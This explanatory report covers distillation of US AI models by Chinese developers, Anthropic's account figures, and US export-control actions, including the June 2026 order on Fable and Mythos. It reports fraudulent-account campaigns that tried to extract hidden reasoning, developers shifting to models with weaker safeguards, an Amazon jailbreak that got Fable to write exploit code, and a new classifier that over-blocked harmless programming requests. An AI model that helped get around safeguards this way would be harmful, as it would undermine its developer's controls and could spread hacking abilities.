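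Some resellers also save their customers' exchanges with Claude and sell them to AI developers, and the Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts, according to Anthropic. A developer that buys transcripts needs no account with Anthropic, so neither a location test nor an ownership test would apply to it.

### How distillation works

These transcripts are valuable for distillation, in which one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). The student must already be fairly capable, because a few million answers are far too little text to teach a model language from scratch.

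The developer prepares questions about the skills it wants, such as fixing bugs in programs, and collects the teacher's answers. It then throws out the bad answers, which is easy for code because the developer can run each program and see whether it works.

Next, it trains the student to predict the teacher's answers one token at a time. For an answer made up of the tokens w₁ to wₙ, the training program calculates a penalty:

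penalty = −[ln p(w₁) + ln p(w₂) + … + ln p(wₙ)]

Here p(w₁) is the probability the student gave the teacher's first token after reading the question, p(w₂) is the probability it gave the second token after also reading the first, and so on. A token that the student gave a probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the penalty, while one it gave 50% adds 0.7. The program adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce the penalty, then moves on to more answers. The student gradually becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written, including in reply to questions outside the training set.

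A developer that distils its own model can do better than an outsider using an API, because it can see the probability the teacher model assigned to every possible next token, often more than 100,000 numbers at each step. The outsider normally sees only the chosen token, perhaps with a few likely alternatives.

Many models reason at length about a hard problem before answering, and a student model learns more from the teacher's full reasoning than from its final answer. Anthropic therefore shows users only a summary of the reasoning, and most of the campaigns it describes tried to recover the full version. In one, a developer tried more than 12,000 requests for the hidden reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the developer used the few methods that worked in a larger campaign.

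Developers can also use a restricted model to grade another model's answers. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had used Claude to score answers for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training favours the attempts that score well. The model being trained then learns from Claude's scores without having to copy its text.

### How a distilled model differs from a copy

Someone who copies a model's weights gets all its abilities at once and needs only the machines to run it. A student model trained on the original's answers mostly learns the skills that the questions covered, and how well it learns them depends on how capable it was before that training. The student's developer also needs enough computing power to train it.

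In return, the developer can choose a student model small enough to run cheaply. This matters in China, where US export controls make powerful processors scarce. A former Alibaba engineer said the attraction is that a team can pay for one difficult answer and keep using it in training, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents.

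Copying a narrow skill from a model may take very little data. AsiaOne describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A developer watching for millions of suspicious requests could easily overlook a project this small. The researchers also warned that too much distillation could leave Chinese developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

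Chinese military researchers have also used this method. The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*, based on another Reuters review, describes more than 80 papers and patents in which researchers used answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train small, specialised models. The small models can run locally, so the US companies could not switch them off.

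Distillation often doesn't transfer a model's safeguards. A copied model still refuses dangerous requests until someone removes that training, but a student model trained only on helpful answers may never learn to refuse. Anthropic reports from its own experiments that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even if the answers contain little about those subjects, because better general reasoning helps across subjects. If that is right, a developer cannot make distillation safe just by training its model to refuse questions about weapons.

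Distillation also has to continue for the student model to keep up with new releases. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If Anthropic had blocked MiniMax that day, MiniMax would have kept everything it had already collected but learned nothing from the new model.

### Anthropic's figures

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (an exchange is one request and its answer). Anthropic's September report gave much higher figures and added other companies. All the numbers below are minimums or approximate, and the daily averages are calculated from them.

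| Company | February report | September report | Period covered in September report | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
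| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure | | |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than 11 times the February total. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but Anthropic's bans had not ended the practice.

Its public accusations don't seem to have done so either. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic had earlier attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June, through more than 25,000 accounts. This count overlaps with the 151 million, so the two should not be added. If the earlier count was complete, at least 122 million exchanges took place in the eight weeks after 5 June, and the daily rate more than tripled. Some of the increase may instead be older traffic that Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba.

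Blocking individual accounts is difficult because the networks are so large. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. That is about one every 100 seconds around the clock, a lot for a person typing but normal for a program. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

The totals probably overstate how much training data the companies got. Moonshot's exchanges included requests it had forwarded for its customers, and it may not have saved all of those for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean text it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude as an ordinary assistant for its own research. However, the totals leave out any exchanges that Anthropic failed to detect, which would raise the true amount.

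Outsiders cannot check the figures because Anthropic has not published its logs. Anthropic is highly confident about who ran the campaigns, based on evidence such as internet addresses, account data and, in February, information from other companies. Some of the data in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of its senior staff. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and lobbies for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so it benefits if people think those companies copy others' work.

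*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how many people mocked the February accusation. Anthropic had recently paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books for training. Comparing the two cases may weaken Anthropic's moral complaint, but it doesn't affect whether the counts are right.

Offering a model only to approved customers may be a stronger barrier. According to the September report, Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos, which it restricts in this way. All the campaigns targeted models that anyone in a supported country could sign up for. Unauthorised users did get into Mythos in April, but creating thousands of fake customers is much harder when each one needs approval.

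### The US accusation and China's denial

By April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had warned that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

On 8 September the NSA, a US intelligence agency, issued an advisory with the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of their campaigns against US AI models, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberInsider reported that the campaigns had involved millions of requests since late 2024 and targeted models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The agencies also listed which models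 each company had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

The agencies went further than Anthropic in describing distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop. Request counts can't establish that, because a company could send 100 million requests and still owe most of its progress to its own engineers.

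China had rejected such claims six weeks earlier, after US officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3. In the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (27 July 2026), a spokesperson called the accusations baseless and a double standard, and said many US companies had distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them.

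The timing argument has some merit. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so an unknown share of the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic counted from May to July came too late to help train it. But MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, which shows that collection can start almost immediately. A developer can also add a late round of distillation to a model it has been training for months.

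Independent researchers also had doubts in July. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that they saw a lack of evidence for the claims about K3 and that some pointed to its technical innovations. Anthropic has since published its figures, and Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported on 30 September that OpenAI had also accused Moonshot. The later evidence makes it much harder to believe that Moonshot did no distillation, but it doesn't show how much K3 gained.

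The charge of a double standard is less persuasive where it rests on Americans using Chinese models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes US developers building products on them. But using weights a company has published for others to use is different from creating fake accounts to get answers a company refuses to sell.

Chinese officials were less absolute in private talks in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, a US official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments. AsiaOne notes that distillation is not itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competing models.

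### How much Chinese progress depends on it

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that the US government sees large-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling distillation one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Both sides have an interest in how much of Chinese models' progress is attributed to distillation. If it is the main reason, US officials can argue that chip controls were working and that China got round them by copying. Chinese developers deserve more of the credit if distillation played only a minor part. Training a model twice, once with the American answers and once without, could settle the question for that model. Only the developers could do this at full scale, and they have little reason to publish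 the result.

The most useful number comes from DeepSeek. Its researchers estimated internally in October that they were three to six months behind the best US models, and that the lag could grow to nine months if they lost all access to distillation, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The difference gives the estimated benefit:

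9 − 6 = 3 months

9 − 3 = 6 months

If this estimate is right, distillation saves DeepSeek a substantial three to six months. But DeepSeek would still be only nine months behind without it, so it must be able to do most of the development itself. The News International does not say where it got the estimate or how the researchers made it. Other companies may also depend on distillation more or less than DeepSeek.

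The estimate also implies that if US developers stopped distillation by DeepSeek completely, they would delay its models by roughly a few months at most and would not keep the abilities out of China permanently. Distillation would also spread abilities beyond China, because several of the accused companies publish their models' weights. Anything Kimi K3 learned from Claude is now available to anyone who can run K3, including people in countries that Anthropic does not serve.

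### Why some Chinese models were late

By late 2026, US developers had made distillation harder. Anthropic blocks requests that it confidently links to a campaign, and can require suspicious accounts to verify their identity. It also prevents new API accounts from changing earlier parts of a conversation in ways that might expose Claude's hidden reasoning. Some of these measures also stop honest customers from seeing the full reasoning and limit how they can use the API.

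The measures had some effect. Anthropic reports that Z.ai tried to distil the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because the safeguards made the results worse. Z.ai's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another US developer's best model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train models they released in October, people with direct knowledge told The Information (Deccan Chronicle, *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models*, 2026). By late November, OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards had slowed Moonshot's work, and it had started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead, according to a Reuters report summarised in Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026).

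British internet users did much the same when a court blocked only The Pirate Bay. Blocking 53 pirate sites worked better, which suggests that US developers would get better results by acting together. Researchers at Fudan University note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have arranged to coordinate against unauthorised distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, although they see the wider dispute as a sign of US unease about China's open models.

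The same Reuters report contained the first evidence of delays to major Chinese models. Z.ai had planned to release its roughly 3-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5 in November but had fallen behind. One person told Reuters that this was partly because of tougher safeguards against distillation. Another obstacle was a new US rule, in effect since 19 November, that requires overseas data centres to have a licence to provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese AI companies. The rule could delay GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later.

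Moonshot faced a longer delay if it lost all its overseas computing power. The gap between its major models could grow from six months to a year or more, and Kimi K4 would not arrive until about mid-2027. The company had recently cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia processors in an Indonesian data centre, according to The News International.

Several outlets carried these stories, but they don't provide independent confirmation. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, points out that all the information comes from insiders who spoke to Reuters and The Information. Employees of a company that is behind schedule may prefer to blame Washington rather than their own mistakes. GLM-5.5 is also about four times the size of GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released in the meantime, and an increase that large can cause delays even without US government action.

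The dates partly separate the two causes. The computing rule took effect in the second half of November. A model due that month should already have finished most of its training, so the rule can explain little of the original delay unless data centres had begun turning Chinese customers away beforehand. Safeguards against distillation are a more plausible cause of that delay. The further delay into 2027 is a forecast, and for both companies it depends mainly on computing power.

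The two causes are also hard to separate because they affect each other. A company with fewer processors has more reason to use another model's answers, so losing them hurts it more. But distillation needs processors to train the student model, which is why Anthropic argues that chip controls limit distillation too.

The delays may not be additive either. Suppose that safeguards make a developer's training data six weeks late and a shortage makes its processors ten weeks late. The developer needs both before it can start training, so the model is ten weeks late, not 16. Removing the safeguards would save no time, while fixing the processor shortage would save only four weeks. In a case like this, there is no single correct way to divide the delay between the two causes.

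The next releases may provide better evidence, because the two companies differ in how much they depend on foreign data centres. Moonshot rents computing power abroad for training and has been looking for more in Europe. Z.ai has partly opened its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips. If GLM-5.5 comes out early in 2027 and Kimi K4 is much later than planned, the computing rule will look like the bigger obstacle. If both are equally late, safeguards against distillation become a more likely explanation, though two models would still be a very small sample.

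## United States export controls on AI models

Anthropic chose to keep Claude out of China and could reverse that decision at any time. Under an export control, a company would not have that choice, because exporting a controlled item without the required licence breaks federal law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes these rules for most American goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Commerce has tried to apply them to AI models twice, to weights in January 2025 and to hosted access in June 2026.

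### What counts as an export

The simplest export is sending or taking something out of the United States. Shipping a crate of processors counts, and so does emailing a controlled weight file to Toronto or carrying it there on a laptop. The rules also cover moving an item from one foreign country to another, or handing it to someone else within a foreign country.

A "deemed export" can happen without anything leaving the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats this as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that US citizens and lawful residents do not count as foreign persons. A company that gives controlled weights to an Indian engineer in San Francisco has therefore legally exported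 them to India if the engineer is on a temporary visa, but not if the engineer has a green card.

Commerce said in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily count as a release of technology, and that potential access does not count because it does not reveal the technology. The deemed-export rule also covers source code, the version of a program that people write and read, but not the compiled version that a computer runs. A foreign student in Boston may therefore run a controlled program even if showing the student its source code would require a licence.

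Published technology and software fall outside these rules altogether. In general, something is published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for instance from an open website. There is little point in requiring a licence to send a customer in Brazil a file that the customer can already download. Harvard Law Review also links the exclusion to the free access to information that the US Constitution's First Amendment protects. The effect on weights is odd: a developer might need permission to send one copy to São Paulo, but not to give copies to the whole world. (A licence exclusion like Meta's might complicate this, since it does restrict who may receive further copies.)

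Not every export of a controlled item needs a licence. Commerce gives each listed item a classification number, which determines the destinations that require a licence. It can also tell a single company by private letter that a particular export now needs one. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and Commerce sent one to Anthropic in June 2026.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration added model weights to the export control list in January 2025, days before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, tightened controls on AI chips and required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations (individual calculations).

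That is a lot of computing. An Nvidia H100 might manage about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in a real training run. With 25,000 of them, the time needed is:

10²⁶ operations ÷ (25,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second) = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

Commerce used the amount of computing in training as a proxy for a model's abilities because larger training runs generally produce better models. Developers also set this amount before training starts, so they would know early whether they needed a licence. Commerce accepted that better measures might emerge. One weakness of this measure is that it can miss distilled models. A student model that had learned from a controlled model might take far fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, in which case the rule would not have covered it, however capable it was.

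For most destinations, Commerce planned to refuse applications unless there was a good reason to approve them. It considered even a single leak extremely dangerous because a terrorist group that obtained the weights might keep the model's abilities permanently, and further copying would be hard to stop.

But companies headquartered in the US or in 18 allied places, including Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, did not need a licence for most exports. They could keep the weights in most of the world, as long as the recipient had the required security measures in place. The exception did not cover Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

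| Who would hold a controlled model's weights | What the rule required |
|---|---|
| US company's data centre in France | No licence if security conditions were met |
| US company's data centre in Brazil | No licence if security conditions were met |
| Brazilian bank in São Paulo | Licence, normally refused |
| Chinese company's data centre in Singapore | Licence, normally refused |
| US company's data centre in Shanghai | Licence, normally refused |
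| Anyone, once the developer publishes the weights | No licence |

The security conditions addressed the danger that one poorly secured foreign site can add more risk than several well-secured ones. Companies had until January 2026 to meet these conditions, eight months longer than they had for the rest of the rule.

Commerce also waived the deemed-export requirement for people who worked for US or allied companies, so Indian engineers at an American developer could keep working on its models. It claimed authority over some weights that had never been in the US, so a Malaysian company that trained a large closed model on Nvidia processors could have needed an American licence to send the weights to Indonesia.

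Cloud companies were also warned that if they trained a large model in the US for the American subsidiary of a company from outside the allied group, they should ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. Otherwise the subsidiary could send its parent a model that the parent would have struggled to train at home.

Commerce did not restrict open weights. It said that no open model was then known to have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that small companies and independent safety researchers benefited from being able to download models. It also let people retrain an open model without bringing it under the rule, provided they used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the computing needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher.

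Closed models were also exempt if they were less capable than the best open model on a set of common benchmarks. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that nobody would steal a weaker model when they could download a stronger one. The exemption would have covered more closed models whenever anyone released a better open one, so a Chinese release such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 could have freed American closed models from control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones. If so, most closed models would have needed a licence for less than a year.

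The rule placed no new restrictions on hosted access, so an American company could still let people abroad query a controlled model through an app or API. The Commerce Department saw this as a way to spread the benefits of AI while keeping the weights in a secure location.

### From non-enforcement to repeal

Most of the rule would have applied from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would repeal the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. According to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, Commerce said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and had damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

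But announcing the repeal did not repeal the rule. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office whether the announcement itself counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect and lets Congress vote to reject them.

The office gave its decision on 12 May 2026, a year after the announcement. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the office found that the repeal planned in the announcement was not yet a final action, so there was nothing to review. But the announcement's instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule because it suspended everyone's duties at once, and Commerce had never sent it to Congress.

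The AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in force, although nobody was enforcing it. A US developer that sent controlled weights to a Brazilian customer in June 2025 could cite Commerce's announcement in its defence. But the government has five years to bring a case, so a later administration might still bring one before mid-2030.

Commerce had planned to formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule by the end of September 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). On 2 December, Gayed (2026) reported in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* that Commerce had repealed the rule, apparently as part of a wider chip rule that it issued in November. The AI Diffusion Rule had created the classification for model weights, so a full repeal would remove that classification too.

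The control on weights was therefore never enforced before its repeal, so there is no evidence about how well it would have worked. It would not have affected Kimi K3 or LLaMA, whose weights anyone could download. It would mainly have stopped American companies from placing their best closed models with weak or untrustworthy partners, whom they already had commercial reasons to avoid.

### The June 2026 order

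Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Anyone in a supported country could use Fable, and separate AI systems called classifiers checked its conversations and blocked those that looked like help with hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

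Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, or a way around the model's safeguards, for Fable. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was in contact with White House officials before the government acted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026).

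Anthropic received the letter from Commerce at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The order took effect immediately and required Anthropic to have a licence before giving any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the US, access to either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

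Commerce gave two legal grounds for the licence requirement. The first was a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a power to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers that the reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using it to cover every foreign person in the world, as Commerce did.

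The letter did not describe the specific danger. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials gave the company only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, which mostly involved asking Fable to read code and fix its flaws. Anthropic objected that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other companies' models could find them without a jailbreak. It also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

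Anthropic later published more detailed tests showing that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also produce the one demonstration of an attack, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, but its rivals could easily check the results. Fortune (2026) also reported that the head of a cybersecurity company who had seen the Amazon research said it was not geared toward offensive purposes.

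If those tests are right, the order kept very little dangerous capability from foreigners, because a hacker in Minsk who lost access to Fable could have got the same help from Kimi K2.7.

Officials could still have had a sensible reason to act. Only the safeguards kept Fable's users from accessing the abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic considered too risky for general release. Anthropic had also said that someone would probably eventually find a "universal" jailbreak that would unlock a wide range of those abilities. Three days after the launch, the government may not have known whether Amazon's method was a minor flaw or the start of something worse. That uncertainty would justify a short pause more easily than one lasting weeks.

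On 26 June Commerce sent a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos requirement. Anthropic could then restore access to Mythos for a set of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The letter exempted no one from the Fable requirement. On the same day another AI developer said it was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request, although it had received no such order.

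Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day, after a 19-day absence. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, researchers at a Commerce Department centre that evaluates AI models tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

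Besides the classifier, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government research. Fortune (2026) took this as an attempt to avoid similar disruption to future releases. As with Italy's block of ChatGPT, temporarily taking away a large part of the developer's market was enough for the authorities to win changes.

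### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce had never before treated the use of a hosted model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Only 17 months earlier, the AI Diffusion Rule had also left hosted access unrestricted.

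The order therefore had to meet two legal tests. The first is whether a model is "technology", which the rules define roughly as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Weights plausibly qualify. But the letter named the models themselves, and Mayer Brown points out that it did not identify any controlled item the models help people develop, produce or use.

The second hurdle is whether Anthropic's letting someone query a model counts as releasing it. A programmer in Berlin who uses Fable sends text to a data centre and gets text back, but never sees the weights or the model's design. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release. The case for a release is much stronger when Anthropic employees work with the weights directly.

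Commerce could respond that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers, so giving them access amounts to releasing the technology slowly. Anthropic's own figures on Chinese developers support the claim that users can do this. Harvard Law Review counters by comparing models to compiled software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a compiled program, yet the deemed-export rule excludes compiled programs. If the possibility of slow, difficult extraction does not make running a program a release, it is hard to see why it should make running a model one.

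The distillation argument also depends on scale. It applies well to a network of 5,000 accounts that sends millions of questions but poorly to the Berlin programmer, and the order covered both.

Harvard Law Review discusses another possibility, raised by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, that a single answer from a model might itself be controlled technology, for example if it told a user in Iran how to make a restricted component. The user clearly receives the answer, so this theory avoids the dispute about release. But it would support controls only on particular answers, and the order covered all use of the models, including uses that involve no controlled technology.

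Anthropic might also have argued that Fable counted as published because so many people could use it, but that is hard to reconcile with its better argument, that users never receive the model. People had received many answers from Fable, but nobody outside the company could copy the model.

The Treasury Department might have had a stronger legal basis, since its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the law behind those sanctions protects the flow of "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify.

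### The court case and the bill in Congress

A court nearly had to rule on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, used Fable to build and run its legal software. On 23 June it sued the government in Washington and asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable and that the order exceeded the government's authority under several laws, including the one that gives Commerce its export powers (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026).

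Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The judge never ruled on whether hosted access can be an export, so Commerce could use the same theory in a similar letter to another developer. Short-lived orders are hard to challenge because the government can lift them before a court reaches the main question, and Anthropic, which had the most to lose, chose to negotiate.

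Congress could settle the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce explicit power over remote use of controlled items. The House of Representatives approved it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, 2026). In mid-November, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) still described it only as having passed the House.

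Mayer Brown sees the bill as evidence that Commerce does not yet have this power, since Congress would otherwise have little reason to grant it. Senator Dave McCormick's office also says in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) that current law "does not explicitly address remote access". This evidence is useful but inconclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

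The House and Senate also have different versions of the bill. The House version covers a foreign person's access over a network to an item under US export jurisdiction, from a different location than the item. That could include access to a hosted model, if a model counts as an item. The Senate version is narrower, covering rented computing infrastructure and only for people and organisations from China and other listed countries, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*.

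A Chinese company that rents processors in Malaysia to train its own model could fall under either the House or the Senate version. The Berlin programmer who uses Claude might fall under only the House version. The Senate text would therefore not have authorised an order as broad as the one in June. The think tank IAPS argues in its paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that senators should widen their definition of cloud infrastructure.

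In the meantime, Commerce has found a way to restrict some remote access without the bill. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the November 2026 licence rule for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies as a control on the end use of the chips. Commerce does not have to show that renting out a processor is an export, because it is regulating what the data centre does with a processor that has already been exported. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that operators must also investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

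The November rule covers chips and servers, not models. Anthropic's June agreement was voluntary, and the company asked the government to turn it into regulation that would apply equally to all leading developers. Mayer Brown suggested that Commerce could publish technical thresholds for the models that concern it, using a temporary classification it keeps for new technologies. Developers would then know in advance whether a model needed a licence, instead of finding out from a letter.

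### Would identity checks have made a difference?

For 19 days the order stopped all foreign use of Fable, which no geoblock has managed. VPNs could not get around it because the service was shut down for everyone, including Americans who used the model to find and fix security flaws.

The order was hard to follow because it covered foreign nationals inside the US as well as people abroad, and an internet address does not show a user's nationality. An order based only on location would have been much easier to follow. Anthropic already refuses service by country, and location databases rarely get the country wrong, so it could probably have blocked most foreign internet addresses that evening and kept serving the US. Some people abroad would have used VPNs, but most would have lost access.

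With more notice, Anthropic could have asked users for documents. To follow the June order, it would have needed proof that each user was a US citizen or lawful permanent resident. The identity checks that online services already run do not quite provide this. Age checks establish when someone was born, Anthropic's checks on suspicious accounts are meant to catch people who hide who they are, and its ownership test applies to companies. A passport or green card would be enough, but many Americans have no passport, and an ordinary driving licence is not sufficient because states also issue them to foreigners.

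The fall in Pornhub's Louisiana traffic suggests that many people who had the right documents would refuse to upload them. The drop might be smaller for Claude, since people are probably less embarrassed about using it, but users who can switch to another chatbot in a minute have little reason to send Anthropic a scan of their passport.

Business customers are harder to check. Anthropic may know that a software company in Ohio holds an account, but not which of the company's staff use Fable or who buys the products built on it. Legion was an American company with staff in Canada, so Anthropic would have learned very little by checking Legion alone. Every business in the chain would have to check its own users and pass on the result. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they needed such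 controls. Employers would also have to be careful, because US law limits how far they can treat workers differently based on citizenship.

Even good checks would let some people through on borrowed or forged documents. Suppose that 10 million foreign users want access and 1% of them succeed:

10,000,000 × 0.01 = 100,000 people

That would still be a large reduction, and it could seriously hinder distillation. A Chinese developer that needs thousands of accounts would have to find thousands of Americans willing to lend their identities, though an intelligence service might need only one.

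It may be easier to vet organisations than individuals, as Commerce did for Mythos in its second letter to Anthropic. Commerce stopped asking about each employee's nationality, and the foreign staff of vetted organisations could use the model too. The AI Diffusion Rule had made a similar allowance for foreign staff at US and allied companies. This approach is practical for a few hundred hospitals, banks and power companies, but it does not cover the millions of people who use a model on their own.

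Checks made in advance could therefore have made the shutdown partial instead of complete. If Anthropic had confirmed the citizenship or residence of a fifth of its American users by 12 June, it could have kept Fable running for them and added others as they sent in documents. The other four-fifths would still have lost the model that evening, along with everyone abroad.

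## What export controls did to encryption software and AI chips

The Commerce Department never enforced its export control on model weights, so evidence on how well such controls work must come from other technologies. For most of the 1990s, the US government tried to keep strong encryption software from foreigners, and since October 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Anyone with a copy of encryption software can easily make more, whereas each chip has to be manufactured and shipped.

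### Strong encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with a secret number, called the key, can read it. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, but each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. Until 1996, the US Munitions List, a list of military goods that need an export licence, included encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*.

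In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every key would take:

40-bit key: 2⁴⁰ ÷ (9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 12 seconds

56-bit key: 2⁵⁶ ÷ (9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days

128-bit key: 2¹²⁸ ÷ (9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 4 × 10²⁷ seconds, or about 10²⁰ years

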